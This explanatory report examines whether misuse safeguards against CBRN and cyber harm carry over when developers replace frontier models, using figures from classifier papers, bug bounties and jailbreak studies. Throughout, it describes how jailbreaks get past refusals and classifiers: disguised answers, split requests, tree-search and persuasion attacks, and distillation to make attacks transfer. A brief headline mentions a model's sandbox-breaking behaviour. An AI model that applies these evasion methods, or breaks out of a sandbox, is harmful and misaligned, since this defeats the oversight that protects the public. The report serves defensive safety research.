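# Reusing misuse safeguards across successive frontier AI models

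## What misuse safeguards are and what a change of model does to them

A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop a user from getting dangerous help from an AI model. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that monitor conversations, rules about who may use which model, or staff who close accounts. Developers use the strictest safeguards against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

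Developers now replace their best models every few months, and with each release they have to find out which existing safeguards still work. The protected model is the one whose requests and answers a safeguard monitors, and the successor model is the newer one that replaces or joins it.

### The path of one request

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a fairly detailed account of the safeguards that apply when a user asks a chatbot for step-by-step help with growing a dangerous virus. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published a shorter one.

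Access rules apply first, because the account determines which model answers and which filters run. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain filters after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The user in this example has an ordinary account, so every filter is on.

The next obstacle is the model's own refusal. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says its models should refuse openly harmful requests. They should answer dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate science or weapon-making, at a high level without the practical steps. Refusal training is the first line of defence but is not robust enough to stand alone, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models. Users get around it with jailbreaks,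 prompts that lead a model to disregard its training. The most worrying kind is the universal jailbreak, one method that gets past the safeguards for most dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes universal jailbreaks as public, plentiful and effective against most models protected only by refusal training.

An external classifier is a separate model that reads the text going in or out and scores it for danger. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Both were trained on synthetic examples generated from a constitution, a set of written rules on allowed and blocked content. But a classifier that sees only the answer can miss disguised content. When attackers told the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", the answer looked innocent on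 its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request that produced it. It scores the answer in batches while the model is still writing and can stop it before it is finished.

An activation probe is a small classifier that does a similar job but takes the protected model's internal activations as input instead of text. These activations are the numbers the model computes at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Since the model computes them anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic on to an external classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

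If the score is too high, the system either blocks the answer or falls back to an older, less capable model. For example, when the classifiers flag a biology request to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, Claude Opus 5 answers it instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

Developers continue to monitor the account afterwards. Slower, more powerful monitors review conversations offline, where a delay of some seconds doesn't inconvenience users. At OpenAI, a blocked answer triggers an automated review and, if necessary, a human one. The company may suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.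 Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls such stacking defence-in-depth, the usual term. Developers stack safeguards because every layer lets some misuse through. With several layers, a change of model can weaken one while leaving others intact.

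### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A classifier or probe produces a score, and the developer picks a threshold at which the system acts. In an invented example, a system scores fourteen exchanges from 0 to 100 and flags any that score 50 or above. The four harmful exchanges score 80, 75, 60 and 40. The ten harmless ones score 65, 45, 35, 28, 27, 25, 24, 22, 21 and 20.

It catches three of the four harmful exchanges, a true-positive rate of 75%. It also flags one of the ten harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. These two rates at the threshold in use are the operating point. Raising the threshold to 70 would remove the false alarm but also let through the harmful exchange that scored 60.

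AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Four harmful and ten harmless exchanges make 40 pairs, and the harmful exchange scores higher in 37 of them, so the AUROC is 37/40, or 0.925. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The calculation does not use the threshold.

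That matters when the model changes. Suppose the successor writes a little differently and every score moves by 20 points, while the threshold stays at 50.

| Scores on the successor model | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0.925 |
| All 20 points lower | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0.925 |
| All 20 points higher | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.925 |

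If the scores are lower, the safeguard fails open and lets through far more than its developer intended, and if they are higher, it fails closed and blocks far more than intended. Neither failure changes the AUROC. Moving the threshold by the same 20 points, which is called recalibration, fixes both. If the successor model instead scrambles the ranking, so that harmful and harmless scores overlap more, no threshold can restore the lost accuracy.

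Real systems run at false-positive rates much lower than 10%, because nearly all traffic is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. If a service handles a million harmless exchanges and 100 harmful ones a day, and its classifier catches 90 of the harmful ones, a 0.1% false-positive rate adds 1,000 false flags, so about eleven of every twelve flags are false. Among harmless exchanges, only the highest-scoring ones matter at such a low rate, and a classifier with an excellent AUROC can still do badly there.

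A classifier's error rates also depend on what its users send it. In a month-long trial, the production system ran silently alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In an experiment in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, retraining a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but raised false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. The classifiers differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is very large.

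The share of harmful material that classifiers block also depends on the test. In that report, Anthropic's release-candidate classifiers blocked all the material from an internal trial on planning a biological attack and 72.3% of the material from a public virology test. Anthropic had not expected them to block 100% of the public test, because it leaves out the most hazardous questions.

### Capability thresholds and lead time

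A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Anthropic applied a threshold of this kind to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. In a trial by Anthropic, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. They scored 25% on average with the internet alone and 63% with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic regarded anything up to 2.8 times as acceptable, but the result was too close to that limit, and results on other tests had worsened too, so the company could not rule out that the model had crossed the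 threshold. As a precaution, it released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3.

Lead time, the interval between recognizing that models are nearing a capability threshold and releasing the first one that may cross it, lets a developer prepare safeguards early. Anthropic published a plan for its ASL-3 layers in October 2024, seven months before it launched a model with them, on the page where it has kept its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Before that launch, it also paid outsiders to attack the new classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. OpenAI prepared in a similar way. In June 2025 it told reporters that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High in biology, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). By then, it was already running early versions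 of the safeguards on o3.

Developers cannot count on seven months, however. In 2024 Anthropic conceded that, with its techniques, it could not confidently predict how far a model was from the next threshold. A developer can also create lead time by waiting, as Anthropic did when it moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, says the reasons for that delay were the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, not misuse.

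### The reuse claim and how it can fail

This report examines the claim that a developer needs most of that lead time only once. After the first build, each successor model would require only the time, labour and computing needed to adapt the existing safeguard. If the first build takes time B and each later adaptation takes time a, then n models take B + (n − 1)a instead of nB. The claim holds only if a is small compared with B and stays small for later models.

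There are decent reasons to believe that safeguards can be reused when the model changes. The constitution and the method for generating training data are not tied to any one model. With both in place, Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to train an updated classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, though putting it into production could take days more. Cunningham and colleagues compared a classifier system guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 with another guarding Claude Opus 4. They judged that the difference in protected model hardly mattered, because the robustness of the whole system depends largely on the robustness of the classifier. They took this claim from earlier work and did not test it in their comparison.

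Developers also act on the claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model has the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier releases. "The same" could mean the same rules, the same trained classifier, or the same threshold. For cyber misuse, Anthropic kept the rules from Claude Opus 5 but temporarily widened the safety margin, the band of probably innocent requests that it blocks as a precaution.

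Reusing a safeguard on a new model can go wrong for three reasons: the signals it relies on have changed, the inputs it receives have changed, or the harm it must prevent has grown.

A change in what the safeguard reads is mostly a problem for probes. A simple linear probe computes

score = σ(W·ψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Every entry in W belongs to one position in one layer of one particular model. If the successor model has layers of another size, the sum cannot even run. If the sizes happen to match, the sum runs and returns a plausible number, but the positions may now encode something else, and no error message appears. A text classifier escapes this, since both models write in the same languages.

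A successor model can change the text that a classifier has to process. It may write longer answers, operate software tools or accept images, and it may attract more working biologists. It may also be better at following an attacker's odd instructions. When Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer hard science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. That loss protects the public a little, because attackers get less reliable answers. A successor that loses less accuracy would make disguised answers more useful to attackers, and classifiers would have to process more of them. Tests on an older model can miss this. In 2025 Anthropic compared the robustness of its new and old classifiers on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a weaker model than Claude Opus 4, which the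 classifiers were about to guard. Inherited safeguards therefore need revalidation, which means testing them again on the successor model before relying on them. Anthropic's rules call for reassessing the safeguards before it releases a novel model, puts an existing one into a new kind of product, or offers a new form of access such as fine-tuning.

An increase in harm is harder to spot, because the safeguard may perform as before. Anthropic based its ASL-3 case on attackers who need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That is tolerable if a weapons project needs steady help for weeks, but much less so if a stronger model can give the same help in an afternoon. The grading of jailbreaks has a similar weakness. Anthropic's testers counted an answer as harmful if it contained at least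 half the detail that the same model would give without safeguards, but half of a strong model's answer may help an attacker more than a weak model's full answer.

The kind of help a model can give may change as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 distinguishes CB-1, meaningfully helping someone with basic training make a known weapon, from CB-2, substituting for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It places the model at CB-1, with some uncertainty. A classifier that misses one harmful exchange in a hundred has the same true-positive rate at either level, but the exchange it misses could be far more dangerous at CB-2.

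## Which safeguards are tied to the model's weights and which stand outside it

How much a developer must rebuild for a successor model depends largely on which safeguards work through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Refusal training, filtering of training data and unlearning all do. A successor trained from scratch starts from random weights, so it keeps none of their effects. External classifiers and account rules are outside the weights, so a developer can apply them to the new model on the day it launches.

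Even when a safeguard is in the old model's weights, the developer can reuse the policies, example answers, graders, data filters and collections of known jailbreaks that shaped the model, because these are separate files and programs.

### How a safeguard gets into the weights

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns most of its facts, including facts about pathogens. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training.

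In refusal training, which is part of post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or has the model write several answers and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. The dangerous knowledge stays in the model. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) cites work on several open models in which refusal depended on a single direction in the activations. Removing that direction restored abilities that training was supposed to suppress, and adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests. Like the numbers in a probe, the direction is specific to one model, so a developer can't simply copy it into a successor.

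Developers can also train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, on a written safety policy. In OpenAI's method, the model first works through requests with the policy in its prompt, and a grader compares its answers with the policy. The model then trains on the best answers with the policy text removed, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that reasoning helps its models follow policies and resist attempts to bypass them. The drawback is that changing the policy requires more training. OpenAI instead puts a narrower set of rules in the instructions that accompany each conversation, partly so that it can update the rules quickly. These rules cover when a model operating a computer must ask the user for confirmation.

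Before pretraining, the developer can filter the data by scoring every document and dropping the dangerous ones, so the model never learns from them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on complete-the-sentence questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They also resisted one type of automated attack better, on average, than models with circuit-breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers.

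Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that a model has already acquired. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make a dangerous text less probable. Other methods locate the knowledge in particular weights or activations, then disturb or retrain those parts. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that these methods often fail, either because people can still elicit the knowledge or because the methods damage useful abilities. The changes are also specific to one set of weights, so a developer has to repeat the procedure on a successor model.

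Some successors start from their predecessor's weights. They inherit at least some of the refusals and, as long as the new training data are clean too, the effect of the filtering. But further training can weaken refusals. When Angell and colleagues trained models on harmless answers from other models, they mixed in 5,120 refusals to keep the safeguards in place.

### Reusing the materials

OpenAI reused safeguards from an older model, GPT-4o, in gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI filtered the pretraining data with GPT-4o's CBRN filters and post-trained gpt-oss with its latest safety algorithms and datasets. It also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. OpenAI did not have to design new filters, but it still had to run the old ones over the data and train the models.

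Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a more detailed account of such a filter in August 2025. They compared six classifiers on synthetic documents by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful documents caught. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a constitution, scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1, but running it over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much. They chose a much smaller model that scored 0.94. They had fine-tuned it with the method Sharma and colleagues developed for guarding conversations, so both safeguards now use that method.

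Chen and colleagues then pretrained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. Filtering had a modest effect, reducing accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or a third. Scores for general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics and ordinary science did not drop significantly. They left open how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

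This filter does not depend on the model that will train on the documents it reads, so Anthropic could run it unchanged on the next corpus, though it might be less accurate there. The prompted Sonnet classifier had scored highest on the synthetic documents, but when the researchers added it as a second check, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filtering. They suspect that real pretraining documents were too different from the synthetic ones. A newer corpus could differ again, so a developer should check a sample of what the old filter flags and misses.

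Outsiders can't tell how common such filters are. Stella Biderman, who leads the research group EleutherAI, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

Developers can reuse old jailbreaks as regression tests, which check that a known failure has not come back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes tests with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, followed by new rounds of automated attacks. The new rounds probably matter more. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used an evolutionary search to generate jailbreaks against each of four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models, then tested each set on the other three generations. Attacks developed against other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 at most 6.7% of the time, while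 attacks developed against Gemma 3 itself succeeded 33.7% of the time. Testing Gemma 3 only with old attacks would therefore have made it look far safer than it was.

Test questions and graders also become outdated. OpenAI built harder tests because its models were scoring close to the maximum on the old ones. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, the score for avoiding hateful content fell from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.868 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the low score to requests for translations of hateful text, which its policy allows, so the fault was in the inherited test rather than the model.

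### Robustness from one version to the next

A developer that reuses its materials sometimes gets a successor that refuses plain requests as reliably as the old model. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested several families of models on ToxiGen, a collection of prompts about demographic groups. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. Refusal behaviour varied less within a family than between families. It was less stable in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), where newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer default refusals than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model gave more.

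The results vary more under attack. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful. Franco used two methods on all three models. In tree search, an attacker model tries many versions of a prompt and develops the promising ones. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker model rewrites the request once, for example by claiming some authority.

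| Successful attacks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the easiest to break, though not on child safety, where tree-search attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time, down from 10.2% for Fable 5. Part of Fable 5's advantage came from answering less often. It replied to 56.1% of the attack prompts, while Fable 5.1 replied to 76.4%. Among prompts that drew a reply, the tree-search success rates were fairly close, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. For persuasion, the gap remained, at 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

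Franco also switched to a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase. The rates don't measure how often an attacker would succeed against the full set of production safeguards, and the test had no separate category for biological weapons.

Mitra tested chemical and biological requests separately. Across the four Gemma generations, in order, attacks on them succeeded 13.0%, 7.4%, 15.7% and 0.0% of the time. For all categories together, the rates were 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3%. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suspects that the change in architecture disrupted its safety training. But Gemma 4 also accepts images and had lower rates, and other changes in training could also explain the regression. Three runs per model are too few for the differences to reach statistical significance, although every Gemma 3 run was worse than every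 Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 run. The AI judge is a weakness of the study, since a larger judge confirmed only 74% of the harmful labels it checked.

OpenAI tests its models without the surrounding safeguards, on prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly. On violent wrongdoing, the share of acceptable answers rose from 0.955 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.975, then fell to 0.971, 0.940 and 0.934, the last for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. On gore, the share fell from 0.877 for GPT-5.2 Thinking to 0.708 for Sol. OpenAI regards the GPT-5.6 models as similar to their predecessors except on gore.

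Refusals of cyber misuse, by contrast, improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques. Because robustness can change in either direction between models, a developer can't assume that refusals are as robust as before, even after a point release. One overall score can also hide a regression in the category that matters most.

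### When jailbreaks carry over

A successor can also inherit weaknesses. Angell and colleagues studied when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another, using 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful to the attacker). They measured an attack's strength on a model by the average of its ten scores, and counted the attack as successful if the highest score was at least 0.5.

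To measure how similar two models are, the researchers recorded each model's activations at the end of 10,000 harmless prompts, four fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they listed its 100 nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity of the two models is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share 50 prompts, they contain 150 different prompts in total, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Because this measure compares neighbours instead of activations, it works for models of different sizes.

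They then calculated an AUROC for each of the 380 ordered pairs of models. Here, AUROC is the chance that a prompt that broke the second model had been stronger on the first than a prompt that failed on the second. Strength on the first model predicted success on the second better when the models were more similar. No very similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

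A correlation like this could have other causes, so the researchers also made models more similar on purpose. They used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers, with only answers to harmless requests as training data. When a Qwen model learned from a Gemma model, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per hundred to about 59. Jailbreaks that were strong against the Qwen model then worked better against the Gemma model. The same happened with the two other pairs they tried. An attacker could do this with a commercial model without sending it a suspicious request.

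Successive models from one developer often share training data and may well be similar enough to share jailbreaks, though the study did not examine successors separately. Mitra's low transfer rates are compatible with a high AUROC, which means that attacks that are strong on one model are more likely than weak ones to work on another, even if most of them fail. Mitra also bred each attack for a particular model and replayed it once, while Angell and colleagues took the worst of ten answers. A developer should expect some old jailbreaks to work on a new model and should not conclude much from the failure of the rest.

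### The case for external classifiers

Angell and colleagues conclude that stronger refusal training can't fix this problem, because the weakness lies in how models represent text. They recommend external classifiers, which a developer can audit, adjust and upgrade without changing the model. The argument is sensible, but their experiments didn't test any external classifiers, so they show only that refusal training is weak.

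External classifiers are usually language models themselves, and jailbreaks can get past them too. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) tested LlamaGuard 2, which Meta made by fine-tuning a Llama model. Given only the prompts, it caught 71.6% of the jailbreaks that an automated attack had written for Llama-3-70B. The rest got past LlamaGuard 2 even though it wasn't their target.

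The guard may share some weaknesses with the Llama model, but it also had no answer to judge. When Cai and colleagues gave it draft answers to each prompt, written by small models, it missed 32.4% fewer attacks on average across two attack methods. The drafts help because many jailbreaks written for large models also transfer to small ones.

When several models share one classifier, a way of disguising harmful requests that fools it can help attackers against all of them. If the developer launches a successor with the same classifier, attackers may already have had months to study it. But fixing the classifier protects all the models at once. How well text classifiers handle a stronger model's answers has to be measured separately.

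External safeguards also work only on the traffic that passes through them. Anthropic had its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Trained refusals have faults, but they are present wherever the weights are used. External classifiers are much easier to carry over to a successor model but can still fail, so the case for them is stronger on upkeep than on protection.

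The table assumes a successor with new weights.

| Safeguard | What it reads | What survives a change of model | What the developer must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, including training on a written policy | The conversation, through the model's own weights | Policy, example answers, graders, known jailbreaks | The training, a search for new jailbreaks, and tests in each category of harm |
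| Filtering of pretraining data | Training documents | The filter and its rules | The scan of the new corpus, a check of the filter's accuracy there, and pretraining |
| Unlearning | The model's weights or activations | The list of knowledge to remove and the test questions | The whole procedure |
| External classifier | The text of requests, answers or both | The trained classifier, its constitution and its training data | Tests on the successor's answers and, where needed, a new threshold or retraining |
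| Activation probe | The protected model's activations | Labelled conversations and the training method | Collection of new activations, probe training and the choice of a threshold |
| Access rules and account enforcement | The user's identity and history | Lists of approved users, bans and review procedures | Decisions about who may use the stronger model, and monitoring of new products |

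## External classifiers facing a stronger model's outputs

An external classifier may catch fewer harmful answers when a developer reuses it on a successor model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case. Anthropic described the first generation in January 2025 and the second in January 2026, and they guarded a series of increasingly capable models.

### From written rules to a threshold

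The constitution comes first, and Sharma and colleagues published one for chemical weapons. It lists harmful topics, such as obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up production, and neighbouring harmless ones, such as school chemistry, household cleaners and common medicines. They consider the harmless topics essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

Next, a model without refusal training writes questions on the topics in the constitution and answers them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the examples, wrap them in known jailbreaks, and have a model invent more attacks. They also add ordinary harmless conversations from contractors.

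With these data they fine-tune two copies of a small language model, which was Claude Haiku 3.5 in the main 2025 version. One copy reads requests. The other reads the answer while the protected model is writing it, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Its training minimises

loss = λ · L_next + Σ L_harm(y, p_t), summed over every position t in the answer.

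Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. The penalty L_harm (binary cross-entropy) grows as p_t moves away from y. L_next is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. Because every token position contributes to the loss, the classifier learns to recognise harmful answers early. In a check on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, it stopped 1.17% of them only after harmful information was visible.

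Finally, the researchers chose a threshold for each of the two classifiers. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. For example, refusals of multi-turn WildChat conversations could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

The synthetic training answers have the style of the model that wrote them, so an inherited classifier was not trained on text from the successor. The thresholds also reflect how the old protected model answered. Either could shift the scores when the model changes.

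According to Anthropic, the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the computing cost and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. Most of the cost came from reading long requests, since the average conversation in the estimate had 19,323 tokens of input and only 607 of output. Sharma and colleagues calculated the 23.7% relative to the cost of running the protected model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The same classifier would add a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive successor, which modestly favours reuse.

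### From two classifiers to a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design. One scattered a harmful request among harmless material, and the other had the model disguise its answer. Their exchange classifier counters both. It is the classifier they had built for requests, run on whole exchanges without special training. This change increased computation by half, because a model the size of Haiku replaced the smaller one that had read the answers.

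They then reduced the compute required by using a two-stage cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which determines whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the first classifier can tolerate many of them. In their system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The production version replaces the first classifier with an activation probe, which uses even less compute.

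To compare the systems, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about CBRN weapons. It counted a single attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The table shows how much compute each system uses relative to the first.

| System | Protected model | Classifiers' base models | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Refusals of real traffic |
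|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Haiku 3.5 and a smaller model | 100% | 0.01871 (13 in 695,000) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | Haiku 3.5 | 150% | 0.00885 (2 in 226,000) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | A smaller model, then Haiku 4.5 | 27.8% | 0.00878 (5 in 569,000) | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Activation probe, then Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.00505 (1 in 198,000) | 0.050% |

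The first row is a new implementation of the 2025 design, so its refusal rate differs from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The 3.5% in the last row is on a different scale from the 23.7% above. Anthropic estimates that the production system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the protected model on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The costs fell by so much that the trend is clear, but the evidence that robustness improved is much weaker. Testers found two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier over 226,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the first system's rate. If the two systems were equally robust and each query were an independent attempt, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. Testers found one vulnerability in the production system, compared with nearly four expected at the first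 system's rate.

The times testers reported also suggest that the exchange classifier was harder to break than the first system. Four attacks got the first system to answer all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The cascade's result was weaker, at an average of 33 hours for each high-risk vulnerability. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

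### Whether the protected model affects the comparison

The first two systems in the table guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues dismiss this difference in a footnote, relying on the 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues.

In the most relevant experiment, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from an earlier bounty programme against several versions of one system. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without refusal training and 14% on the same model with it. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers were low because many testers had reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless. Classifiers clearly did more than refusal training, but every version used the same underlying model, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a classifier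 is reused with a different model.

To separate the classifier's effect from the model's, Anthropic would have needed to test both classifier systems with both models, which makes four combinations. It tested two, the old classifiers with Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier with Opus 4. The exchange classifier could account for the entire fall from 0.01871 to 0.00885. It could also account for only part of the fall, if Opus 4 refuses more attacks by itself. If Opus 4 is instead harder to guard, the classifier's effect could be larger than the fall. For reuse, the most important untested combination is the old classifiers with Opus 4.

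The exchange classifier and the cascade both guarded Opus 4, so any difference between their results was not due to the protected model. But between the two tests, Anthropic changed the classifiers' base models, replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward and gave testers sample questions with grading rubrics. Better-equipped testers may have made the cascade look weaker than it was. The production system then guarded a different model. Every system also had newly trained components, so none of these comparisons shows how well an unchanged classifier works on a successor model's outputs.

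In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology prompts, collected answers from Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and scored all the exchanges with the same Anthropic classifier. Most jailbreaks almost never got past it, whichever model had answered. The strongest, which an automated search had optimised against the classifier, got past it 92% to 100% of the time on all three models, a difference of only two prompts out of 25.

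This supports the footnote, since the same attacks were strong or weak on each model. But a developer who wants to reuse a classifier needs to test the old classifier on a new model's answers. Zhu and colleagues used the latest deployed classifier, so for the older models they tested a new classifier on an old model's answers. With only 25 prompts, they could also have missed a fairly large change in the catch rate.

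### Why stronger models may be harder to guard

When an attacker disguises a request, the protected model makes more mistakes because it has to decode the request, solve the problem and often encode its answer. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax.

Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's accuracy above chance, and the second removed about half. These losses did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the wide gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could develop a third with a smaller loss.

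Zhu and colleagues measured how the loss changes with the strength of the model. They ran their 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and counted the best result, as a determined attacker would, and they did the same for the undisguised questions. Averaged over the five sets, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the maximum time to think. These are their results for GPQA Diamond:

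| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy under 28 jailbreaks | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
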